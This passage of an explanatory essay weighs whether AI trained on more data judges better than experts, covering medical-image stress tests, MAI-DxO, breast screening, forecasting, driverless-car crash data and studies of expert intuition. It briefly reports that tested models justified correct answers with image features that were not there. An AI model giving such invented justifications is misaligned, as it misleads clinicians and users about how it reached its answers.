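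One remedy is to discard some of the ordinary examples. If the developers keep only 100 of the 1,900 ordinary photographs, relying on the background leaves 100 exceptions among the remaining 200 photographs, while relying on shape leaves only about 20. Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked for very large models, but that giving the unusual examples more weight did not. This is probably because a large model has already memorized the unusual examples, so their loss is almost zero and multiplying it by 19 makes almost no difference. A small model can't memorize them, so extra weight forces it to find a better rule.

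Whether larger models rely more on shortcuts depends on how rare the exceptions are and how clear the shortcut is compared with the real sign. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* describes Sagawa and colleagues' finding as a result about training that gives extra weight to the unusual group. The larger versions of CLIP, which did better, had learned from far more varied images than those in the two collections Sagawa and colleagues used.

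### Medical questions with the picture removed

All of these models are much less capable than current chatbots, which can answer difficult medical questions about images. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published stress tests of whether such chatbots depend on the right information. The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The simplest test removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. On questions from *JAMA*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 87 to 83 percent. Doctors who reviewed the questions judged that the text was usually enough to answer them, so the small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model. But a high score on these questions is weak evidence of how well a model reads images.

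The researchers then selected questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They also changed the order of the options or replaced the four wrong ones with other plausible diagnoses.

| Version of the questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
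| Original, with image | 66% | 67% | 46% |
| Image removed | 38% | 37% | 3% |
| Image removed, options reordered | 32% | 33% | 1% |
| Image removed, wrong options replaced | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| With image, wrong options replaced | 91% | 93% | 84% |

Without the image, GPT-5 got nearly twice as many answers right as it would have by guessing. Reordering the options reduced this advantage, and replacing the wrong options with new ones eliminated it. GPT-5 must therefore have got some help from the original options. It may have seen the questions during training, or the wrong options may have been easy to rule out for reasons unrelated to the patient.

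GPT-4o's low score of 3 percent partly reflects better judgment, because it often declined to answer when the image was missing, as a careful doctor would. The newer models were more accurate with the image but also more likely to guess without it.

The last row of the table is more favorable to the models. With the image and new wrong options, GPT-5 got 91 percent right, far more than it could have without the image. The original wrong options were probably very similar to the right answer, and the replacements were easier to rule out.

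In another test, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81 to 48 percent, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 37 to 42 percent. Despite its large drop, GPT-5 was still more accurate than GPT-4o on the altered questions, like model B in Taori and colleagues' example. Whether GPT-5 is an improvement depends on whether you judge it by its accuracy or by how much accuracy it loses.

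Reviewers also read the models' explanations and found that the models justified some correct answers with features that were not in the image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. On the *New England Journal* questions, it lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini.

### Did the tests come too late?

By the time the results appeared, OpenAI and Google had replaced the models tested. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published the same month, describes GPT-5.5 Instant as a substantial step forward in health. OpenAI also says that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71 percent in two months. The company measured this by running its own monitoring system on real conversations, and that system may miss some kinds of mistakes.

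TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialized medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on medical benchmarks. But GPT-5 had also scored well on benchmarks, and the new results don't answer the criticism in the stress tests that a model can score well for the wrong reasons.

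The age of the models is a good reason not to quote these percentages as facts about current AI, but it is weaker evidence that the problem has gone away. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, accuracy on questions that needed the image rose by 20 points when the image was provided, while the tendency to guess without the image got worse. A later model might have fixed both problems, or only become more accurate.

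Running the same tests on the models of late 2026 would settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a repeat. ClinEdge, from October 2026, comes closest. The systems it tested often passed a case in one question format and failed it in the other, which suggests that newer systems can still be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. However, the test was small and didn't remove or replace any images.

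A repeat would be more informative if it measured robustness separately from accuracy. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* did this by giving 16 models unmodified exam questions, then altering only the ones each model had answered correctly. Any new mistakes must come from the alteration or from chance, and asking the original questions several times would show how much was chance.

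### How much of the progress came from more data?

Newer models have closed many gaps quickly, and the best AI score on Radiology's Last Exam rose sharply within months. But developers usually change the training method, computing power and the model's ability to reason along with the data, so the improvement doesn't show what adding data alone would have done.

The choice of test can also make progress look faster than it is. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that among models better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 on ImageNet-A. They also mention a similarly built language test on which the best model scored 59 percent and a human expert 85 percent. Two months later, a new model scored 86 percent. Later models may pass such tests simply because they make different mistakes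 from the model used to choose the questions.

Some improvements needed no additional data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, set aside a fifth of the training examples and looked for a pattern among those where an ordinary model gave the right answer a low probability. They then trained a small correction for similar cases, without anyone having to identify in advance which patients the model might misjudge. On intensive care records, this raised accuracy for the group of patients the model served worst from 72.1 to 78.2 percent. On records of heart patients, where the ordinary model was already at 93.3 percent, the gain was only 0.9 points.

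The revised sepsis model also improved after changes unrelated to the amount of data, including a different type of model and adjustment to each hospital's own records. OpenAI credits its progress on health questions to better models and to evaluation led by physicians. More data may also have helped in both cases, but neither company has published a comparison that would isolate its effect. In Go, where the amount of data is known, later versions of KataGo trained on many more games and still lost to new ring attacks.

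To isolate the effect of data, a developer would have to train models that differ in only one respect at a time. Suppose the results on some test were:

| | Old training method | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 30% | 45% |
| Additional data | 33% | 51% |

The scores of the first and last models show a rise of 21 points, but not whether the data or the method produced most of it. The other two scores show that the additional data added 3 points with the old method and 6 with the new one, while the new method added at least 15. Fang and colleagues could make comparisons like this because their models were fairly cheap to train. For the largest models, each extra combination of data and method could require another very expensive training run, and only the developers have the data needed to do it.

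## Where has more data produced better judgment than experts have?

Several AI systems trained on a great deal of data now match or beat experts, although few developers isolate the effect of the data. In medicine, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one of the widest recent margins over doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36 percent with access to textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without it. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

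### Diagnosing a patient step by step

Most medical AI examines all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. MAI-DxO has to ask for them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how an earlier version of the test worked:

1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient.
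2. It then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only what that question or test would show. If the file doesn't mention the test, the model invents a plausible result.
4. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

MAI-DxO has an existing language model play five doctors who debate each step of a diagnosis. One ranks the most likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics and ordered a brain scan. Its tests and visits cost $3,431, and its diagnosis was wrong. With MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis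 for $795.

However, o3 achieved most of the accuracy without the debate. In the 2025 study, the standard version of MAI-DxO raised o3's score from 78.6 percent alone to 81.9 percent and cut the average cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735, without new training data.

The 21 doctors in that study had a median of 12 years' experience, but Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source so they couldn't find the published answers. The doctors' average accuracy was 20 percent, which led to the claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate. In the *Science* results, letting doctors use references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, or about a quarter of it.

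The doctors still had no colleagues to consult. All 21 in the earlier study were generalists, who would normally send a patient with a suspected rare cancer to a specialist, and the new study didn't include specialist teams either. MAI-DxO has beaten individual doctors on cases that a hospital would usually give to several people. Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital team would be the better comparison.

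The models could have memorized the answers, because the journal's cases, though behind a paywall, may have been in the training data. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the others. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain much of its lead.

The journal also chooses its cases for their difficulty, and none of the patients was healthy, so the 2025 study couldn't measure false alarms. The *Science* study added a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. This makes it less likely that the system is only good at medical puzzles. But these were simulations too, and EconoTimes notes that they don't show whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess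 Medical Center in Boston.

### Second opinions in an emergency department

A separate group, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), had already tested an AI model on the records of 76 real emergency patients from that hospital. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, they asked OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists for up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

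| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse assesses urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more of them than the better of the two physicians did. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients, which could easily be chance. The commentator allenlimd concludes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model has an advantage mainly when information is sparse. Another possible explanation is that many diagnoses become obvious once a full set of test results is available, so neither the model nor the physicians can do much better than the other.

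In this comparison, both o1 and the two physicians worked only from text, so they couldn't see how ill someone looked or examine them. This probably put the physicians at a greater disadvantage, since they rely on such cues in ordinary practice and o1 can't use them. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, which is a different task from naming the disease.

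The gap was much larger in another of the study's experiments, which used five written cases about how to manage a patient. An early version of o1 scored 89 percent, and doctors using ordinary references scored 34 percent. Allenlimd argues that the scoring favored long answers. One question awarded points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests, so a model that listed everything would score well. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study. The emergency department experiment avoids most of these problems because it limited everyone to five diagnoses and used the same graders for the model and the physicians.

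The paper's 2024 draft, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had a stronger title than the published version, although the emergency department scores barely changed. The published title fits the evidence better, because two internists are a small sample of doctors and the model might not do as well on harder records. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that it would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had been in the hospital for a month. However, o1 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

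Doctors who can use an AI do not always outperform the AI alone. On the same five management cases, doctors who could use the older model GPT-4 scored 41 percent, about the same as GPT-4 alone and less than half the early o1's score. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a comment in a *BMJ* journal, notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. It adds that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced AI system before.

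### Breast screening with AI and radiologists together

The best evidence that combining AI with radiologists can work comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), which is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

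The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They include interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next appointment.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44 percent fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that screening with AI was not noticeably worse, which it did.

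The rise in sensitivity (338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group) is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women developed an interval cancer, which is one that causes symptoms before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later, or in some cases never. Finding a dangerous cancer years early may save a life, but treating one that would never have caused harm is needless. Later screening rounds should help show how many of each there were.

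In MASAI, nothing was withheld from the radiologists who worked with the AI, and those in the control group worked with a colleague as usual. The comparison was therefore fairer than in the diagnostic studies, but it tested radiologists working with the AI rather than the AI's judgment alone. The AI did not have an enormous lead in experience either. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, about as many as a radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms a year would read in forty years.

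### Hurricanes and world events

Some of the clearest successes have come in forecasting, where forecasters find out whether they were right much sooner than doctors do. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

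The model does just as well against human forecasters. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to September 6 of that year's season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

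These forecasters are experts doing their usual job. They also use AI models, and the center ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. Their official forecasts were less accurate than that model's, even though they could consult it. One season is still a limited test, because a few unusual storms can change the averages, and in an earlier comparison DeepMind's technology tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

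DeepMind said in 2025 that it had trained the model on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones and decades of global weather data. A forecaster who follows about 30 storms a year would see 900 in thirty years. The model's total is only five or six times that, so the number of storms alone seems unlikely to explain its lead. The model may have learned a lot from the global weather data about the winds that steer a storm.

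AI has also caught up with people at predicting world events. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the probability of events such as elections and policy decisions. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won the contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

A second comparison pitted a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. In Metaculus's usual scoring, if the professionals gave what actually happened a probability of *p* and the AI systems gave it *q*, the professionals' lead on that question is:

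100 × ln(*p*/*q*)

In spring 2025, the professionals led the AI systems by an average of 20 points. They would have that lead if they gave the actual outcome a 61 percent chance whenever the AI systems gave it 50 percent. On questions from May to August 2026, their lead was only 0.26 points, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. This is a statistical tie, so in this contest AI has matched professionals but not surpassed them. It is again unclear how much of the improvement came from more data.

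Computer-checked mathematics gives an AI system even better feedback than forecasting does, because a program can verify every step of a proof and the system can learn from the result immediately.

### Driverless taxis

In driving, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the strongest record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

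The main difficulty was making the two sets of crashes comparable. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) therefore used the description of each incident to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and kept only 22 percent of the crashes that all companies' automated cars had on public roads.

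This left Waymo with 64 driverless crashes. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 200. Even if the researchers had wrongly discarded as many of Waymo's crashes as they kept, the total of 128 would still be 36 percent below 200. Chance is also unlikely to explain the drop from 200 to 64, since random variation in a count of 64 would put the reduction between about 60 and 76 percent.

Waymo's crash rate varied by city. It was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often.

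The comparison is between Waymo's taxis and everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right standard for deciding whether the taxis make streets safer, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive professional. Much of the benefit may come from the taxis never being distracted.

### Why Tesla's extra miles don't settle the matter

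Tesla's fleet has driven about 200 times as many miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Waymo's cars drove in the IIHS study. If the amount of data alone determined driving skill, Tesla's system should drive much better than Waymo's. In late 2025, Tesla reported that drivers using the system in North America covered about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver.

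Critics dispute this comparison for several reasons. Teslas are newer than the average car, and their owners may use the system more on easy roads or in good weather. Tesla detects crashes from its own cars' data, while the national average comes from government crash statistics, so the two may not count the same events. Noah Goodall's *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2021) examined similar figures for Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared once he accounted for how much of the driving was on highways.

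The biggest problem is that a person supervises Tesla's system. Suppose a system would crash once every 100,000 miles on its own, but its driver prevents 98 percent of those crashes. The car would then crash once every 5 million miles. Waymo's cars had a police-reportable crash about once every 780,000 miles, so the supervised car would appear more than six times as safe, although its system alone would crash nearly eight times as often. The share of crashes that Tesla drivers prevent is unknown. Supervision can also make driving less safe, because people lose concentration when they have little to do, and many trust these systems too much.

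Federal crash reports don't resolve the dispute. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal American crashes in which Tesla's software was reportedly in use. Software can be on during a crash without causing it, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports because companies don't have to say how many miles their cars have driven. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

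Tesla has also asked the government to keep its crash descriptions confidential, and they are redacted in the public records. The IIHS researchers relied on such descriptions to decide which crashes to count, so outsiders can't repeat their analysis for Tesla even if they estimate the mileage. The evidence that Tesla's system is safe therefore comes mostly from Tesla, though the secrecy doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

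Even perfect crash data wouldn't reveal what each company's training data had contributed. The two systems differ in too many ways:

| | Waymo | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers | Mainly cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | No need for such maps |
| Where it drives | Selected areas of certain cities | Most roads |
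| Who is responsible | The company, with no driver | A driver who must stay alert |

Waymo may do well with fewer miles because lasers make it easier to judge distances, or because its cars stay in places it has mapped and tested. Tesla is trying to drive almost anywhere, which is harder and may require far more data.

### What the successes have in common

Four conditions might explain why these systems did well: labels that come from outcomes rather than opinions, training data that resembles the cases the system is used on, quick feedback, and testing where the system is used. DeepMind's hurricane model meets all four. It learned from the known paths of past storms and now forecasts new ones, and anyone can check its forecasts within days. Waymo comes close, since it trains and tests in the cities it serves and learns about crashes at once, but crashes are too rare to provide most of the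 training its cars need.

The other systems fit less neatly:

| System | What settles the right answer | Data close to the cases of use? | Time until the answer is known | Tested in the place of use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the MASAI trial | Biopsies and later diagnoses | Yes, mammograms | Up to two years or more | Yes |
| Metaculus forecasters | Events | Partly, mostly general text | Often weeks or months | Yes |
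| o1 in the emergency department | Final diagnosis | Partly, mostly general text | Often days | Real records, but no live patients |
| MAI-DxO | Published diagnosis | Partly, mostly general text | Immediate in the simulation | No |

The breast-screening system succeeded without quick feedback. A woman whose cancer goes unnoticed may not find out for two years, so neither the AI nor the radiologists can learn promptly from the mistake. The developers could instead train the system on old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. Quick feedback therefore seems less important for training when a good archive exists. It still matters once the system is in use, because a hospital with slow feedback could use it for a long time before noticing that it had begun to miss cancers.

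The emergency department study casts doubt on another condition, because o1 did well on patients' unedited records even though OpenAI didn't build it to diagnose emergency patients. General text may be closer to a patient's file than it seems, since both describe symptoms and diseases in words. General-purpose models have had much more trouble with difficult scans.

The evidence is strongest for the importance of outcome labels. The revised cost-prediction model and the knee-pain model improved on their predecessors when researchers chose a label closer to what they wanted to know, without adding patients. The original sepsis model was trained on plenty of data from hospitals much like those that used it, but its labels came from billing codes, and it performed badly.

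Still, a list of conditions drawn from successes will tend to fit those successes, so a system that met the conditions and failed is more revealing. KataGo learned from the results of games, got feedback after every one and had beaten strong players in real play. It was still highly vulnerable to ring attacks, because its opponents could choose positions unlike those it had trained on.

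## What does a count of cases leave out about human expertise?

Amateur Go players can see the danger in a ring position that KataGo misjudged after training on tens of millions of games, so their judgment can't depend only on how many games they have played. The argument that AI should judge better because it has seen more cases assumes that experts judge well largely because they have seen many. If so, doctors should generally get better as they gain experience.

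### Doctors with more years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. In almost three-quarters of these, more experienced doctors did worse on at least some measures. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered later research, and its results tend in the opposite direction.

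| More experienced doctors did | Studies up to mid-2004 | Studies from mid-2004 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| About the same | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| Best in mid-career | 2 (3%) | Not reported |

The disagreement may partly reflect what the studies measured. Of the 62 earlier evaluations, 55 tested doctors' knowledge or whether they followed current standards of care, and only 7 measured patient outcomes. All 12 studies of knowledge favored younger doctors. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which heart attack treatments save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that research had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. Medicine had changed since the older doctors trained, which is a kind of distribution shift, and treating more patients in the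 old way wouldn't have helped them with it.

The later review found the clearest benefit of experience in patient safety, particularly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split across 17 studies. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of nonsurgical care favored younger doctors. Surgeons may improve with practice, but weaker ones may also stop operating sooner.

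Years in practice only roughly measure how many cases a doctor has seen. One of the strongest studies that Choudhry and colleagues reviewed covered 39,007 heart attack patients and accounted for how many patients each doctor saw. Mortality still rose by 0.5 percent for every year since the doctor's graduation, though the margin of error was about as large as the effect.

### Radiologists who read more mammograms

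Breast screening programs record how many mammograms each person reads, so they allow a more direct test. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) compared 759 readers in England. On average, those who read 2,000 women's mammograms a year called back 58 of every 1,000 women for more tests, while those who read 15,000 called back 38. Both groups found between 7 and 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so the busier readers raised about 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 but didn't find more cancers. The researchers caution that practice may not explain the difference, because screening centers may give more work to readers who are already good.

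*Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a similar study of 121 radiologists in Norway. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* adds figures for the highest volumes. The AUCs in the last column can be calculated from the study's results but are not reported in it.

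| Mammograms read during the study | Sensitivity | Share of healthy women flagged | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89% | 6.7% | 0.973 |
| 20,000 | 89% | 3.6% | 0.984 |
| 100,000 | 88% | 3.2% | 0.984 |
| 180,000 | 85% | 2.3% | 0.984 |

The calculation assumes that a radiologist's level of suspicion follows a bell curve for women with cancer and another of the same width for women without. Then:

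AUC = Φ((z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)) / √2)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and Φ converts it back. For the first row, z(0.89) is 1.23 and z(0.933) is 1.50. Their sum divided by √2 is 1.93, and Φ(1.93) is 0.973.

If the assumption is roughly right, radiologists got better at telling cancer from healthy tissue over their first 20,000 mammograms, and that ability stayed the same over the next 160,000. After the first 20,000, they flagged fewer healthy women only because they had become more reluctant to flag anyone, so they also missed more cancers. However, the counts leave out mammograms read before the study began, and some radiologists may already have had years of practice by then.

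Other studies disagree about whether reading more cases helps radiologists find cancer. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between reading volume and sensitivity and five that found a positive one. AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* describes a test where radiologists did better if they had more years of experience or read more mammograms a year, but those who read fewer than 1,000 a year didn't necessarily improve over their careers. In the recent skin cancer study, too, the physicians who had used dermoscopy longest were the most accurate.

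### When experience leads to good intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works well. When they compared their views, they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

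- The environment has stable regularities, so that the cues an expert can observe are a reliable guide to what is happening or what will happen next.
- The expert has had a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Infection affects newborns in fairly regular ways, and the nurses see many sick babies and soon find out which ones are infected. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

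Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information showed that a stock was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. A stock picker gets feedback every day and may make thousands of decisions, but can learn almost nothing reliable from them. Some will do well by luck and become confident in a skill they don't have.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them himself, and every new case made his intuition look better.

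How many cases an expert needs depends on the task. By one estimate, chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play. But a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either. Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and not another. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail.

### Formulas that beat clinicians

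When the regularities are weak, a simple formula can often do better than an expert. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000, Grove and colleagues analyzed 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference.

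These formulas didn't need much data. Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study used the personality test results of 861 patients, fewer than a clinician with five new patients a week would see in four years. Twenty-nine clinicians judged from the results whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. A rule that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was more accurate than all of them, even after they had practiced extensively.

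Goldberg also fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgments. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The likely reason is that people are inconsistent. Suppose a clinician weighs the test scores in a certain way on average, and this rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. The clinician doesn't apply it in exactly the same way every time, so the actual judgments have a correlation of only 0.8 with the rule. If the variation is random, their correlation with the truth is:

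0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

A formula that applies the same rule every time gets the full 0.5. More experience would help the clinician only by improving the rule or by getting the clinician to apply it more consistently.

The number of cases didn't decide who judged better here either, though this time the machine did well with few. These results don't show that formulas are better at everything. Kahneman and Klein point out that the studies mostly involved outcomes that are hard to predict, and that the formulas' own predictions were often wrong. They found no clear example of a formula using a strong cue that clinicians had missed. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that rules and doctors probably differ in diagnosis because they use different thresholds for calling someone sick, so which is better depends on the harm done by each kind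 of error.

### Reasoning about causes

Experts also use knowledge that doesn't come from remembered cases, such as an understanding of how a body or a machine works. Klein and colleagues studied fire commanders, who have to act too quickly to compare options. The commanders usually thought of a single plan, suggested by fires they had seen before. They then imagined carrying it out in the building in front of them and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They needed to understand how fire spreads to judge whether a plan based on past fires would work in a building they had never entered.

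Such reasoning can be wrong. Giving lidocaine to every heart attack patient seemed sensible because the drug can suppress dangerous heart rhythms, but research showed otherwise.

AI systems have narrowed this difference, but it's hard to say by how much. Language models learn from textbooks as well as case reports, and when MAI-DxO asked a patient about hand sanitizer, it seemed to be reasoning about causes. But models in the 2026 stress tests sometimes justified correct answers with features that weren't in the image, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

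Understanding causes may also matter less than it seems. Google's newer weather models don't solve the equations of atmospheric physics, but on several measures they predict record heat better than a model that does.

### Knowing the patient

A doctor can compare today's scan with last year's, or notice that a patient they have known for years seems unusually confused. Doctors no longer have an advantage over AI in using the part of this knowledge that is written down. In the 2026 emergency department study, o1 made better use of patients' records when they arrived than two experienced physicians did.

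More information doesn't help every model, though. In the skin cancer study, PanDerm did worse when it was also given ordinary photographs and the patient's details. If nobody writes down that a patient looks much worse than yesterday, a model that reads only the record can't use that information. This difference in information will probably last longer, although cameras and recorded conversations could reduce it.

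### Asking for more information

Asking a question or ordering a test can improve a diagnosis more than any number of past cases. Suppose two diseases look identical on an X-ray, and 60 percent of patients with that appearance have the more common one. A model trained on a billion such X-rays can do no better than name the more common disease every time and be right 60 percent of the time. A doctor who orders a blood test that is correct for 95 percent of patients with either disease will be right 95 percent of the time.

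Most systems that read scans can't order a test, but this is a limit of their design rather than of AI in general. MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and tests, and in the October 2026 results it was far more accurate than doctors on difficult cases. Those cases were simulated, so they don't show how well the system would question a frightened or forgetful patient. MAI-DxO also can't feel a swollen abdomen. Systems that can ask for more information don't always do so, as the failures in ClinEdge showed.

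### Finding out what happened

Doctors can also learn from what happens to their patients afterward, but many get few chances. Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, studied 96 American radiologists who screened women for breast cancer. When a radiologist flags a mammogram, the woman returns for more imaging, which a different radiologist may interpret. In a typical year, 38 percent of the radiologists interpreted this additional imaging for 25 or fewer of the women whose mammograms they had flagged.

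| Own flagged cases followed up per year | Sensitivity | Share of healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% |

Buist and colleagues suggest that radiologists may improve by following up more of their own cases. But the formula used for the Norwegian radiologists gives an AUC of about 0.95 both for those who did more follow-up and for those who did less, so the first group may just have been more willing to flag a mammogram. The two groups' patients may also have differed, since the study's figures imply about 5.2 cancers per 1,000 women in one group and 3.8 in the other.

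AI systems are often worse than doctors at learning from their mistakes, because a model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use. It learns nothing from a patient it misjudged unless the developers retrain it. Some developers already allow retraining on local records, as Epic does for its revised sepsis model.

This difference may not last and could even reverse. Radiologists can't learn which cancers they missed by following up the cases they flagged, because they never flagged those women. But cancer registries record many of the missed cancers when they are diagnosed later. Developers can match these records to old mammograms from hundreds of thousands of women and train a model on cancers that any radiologist in a screening program missed.

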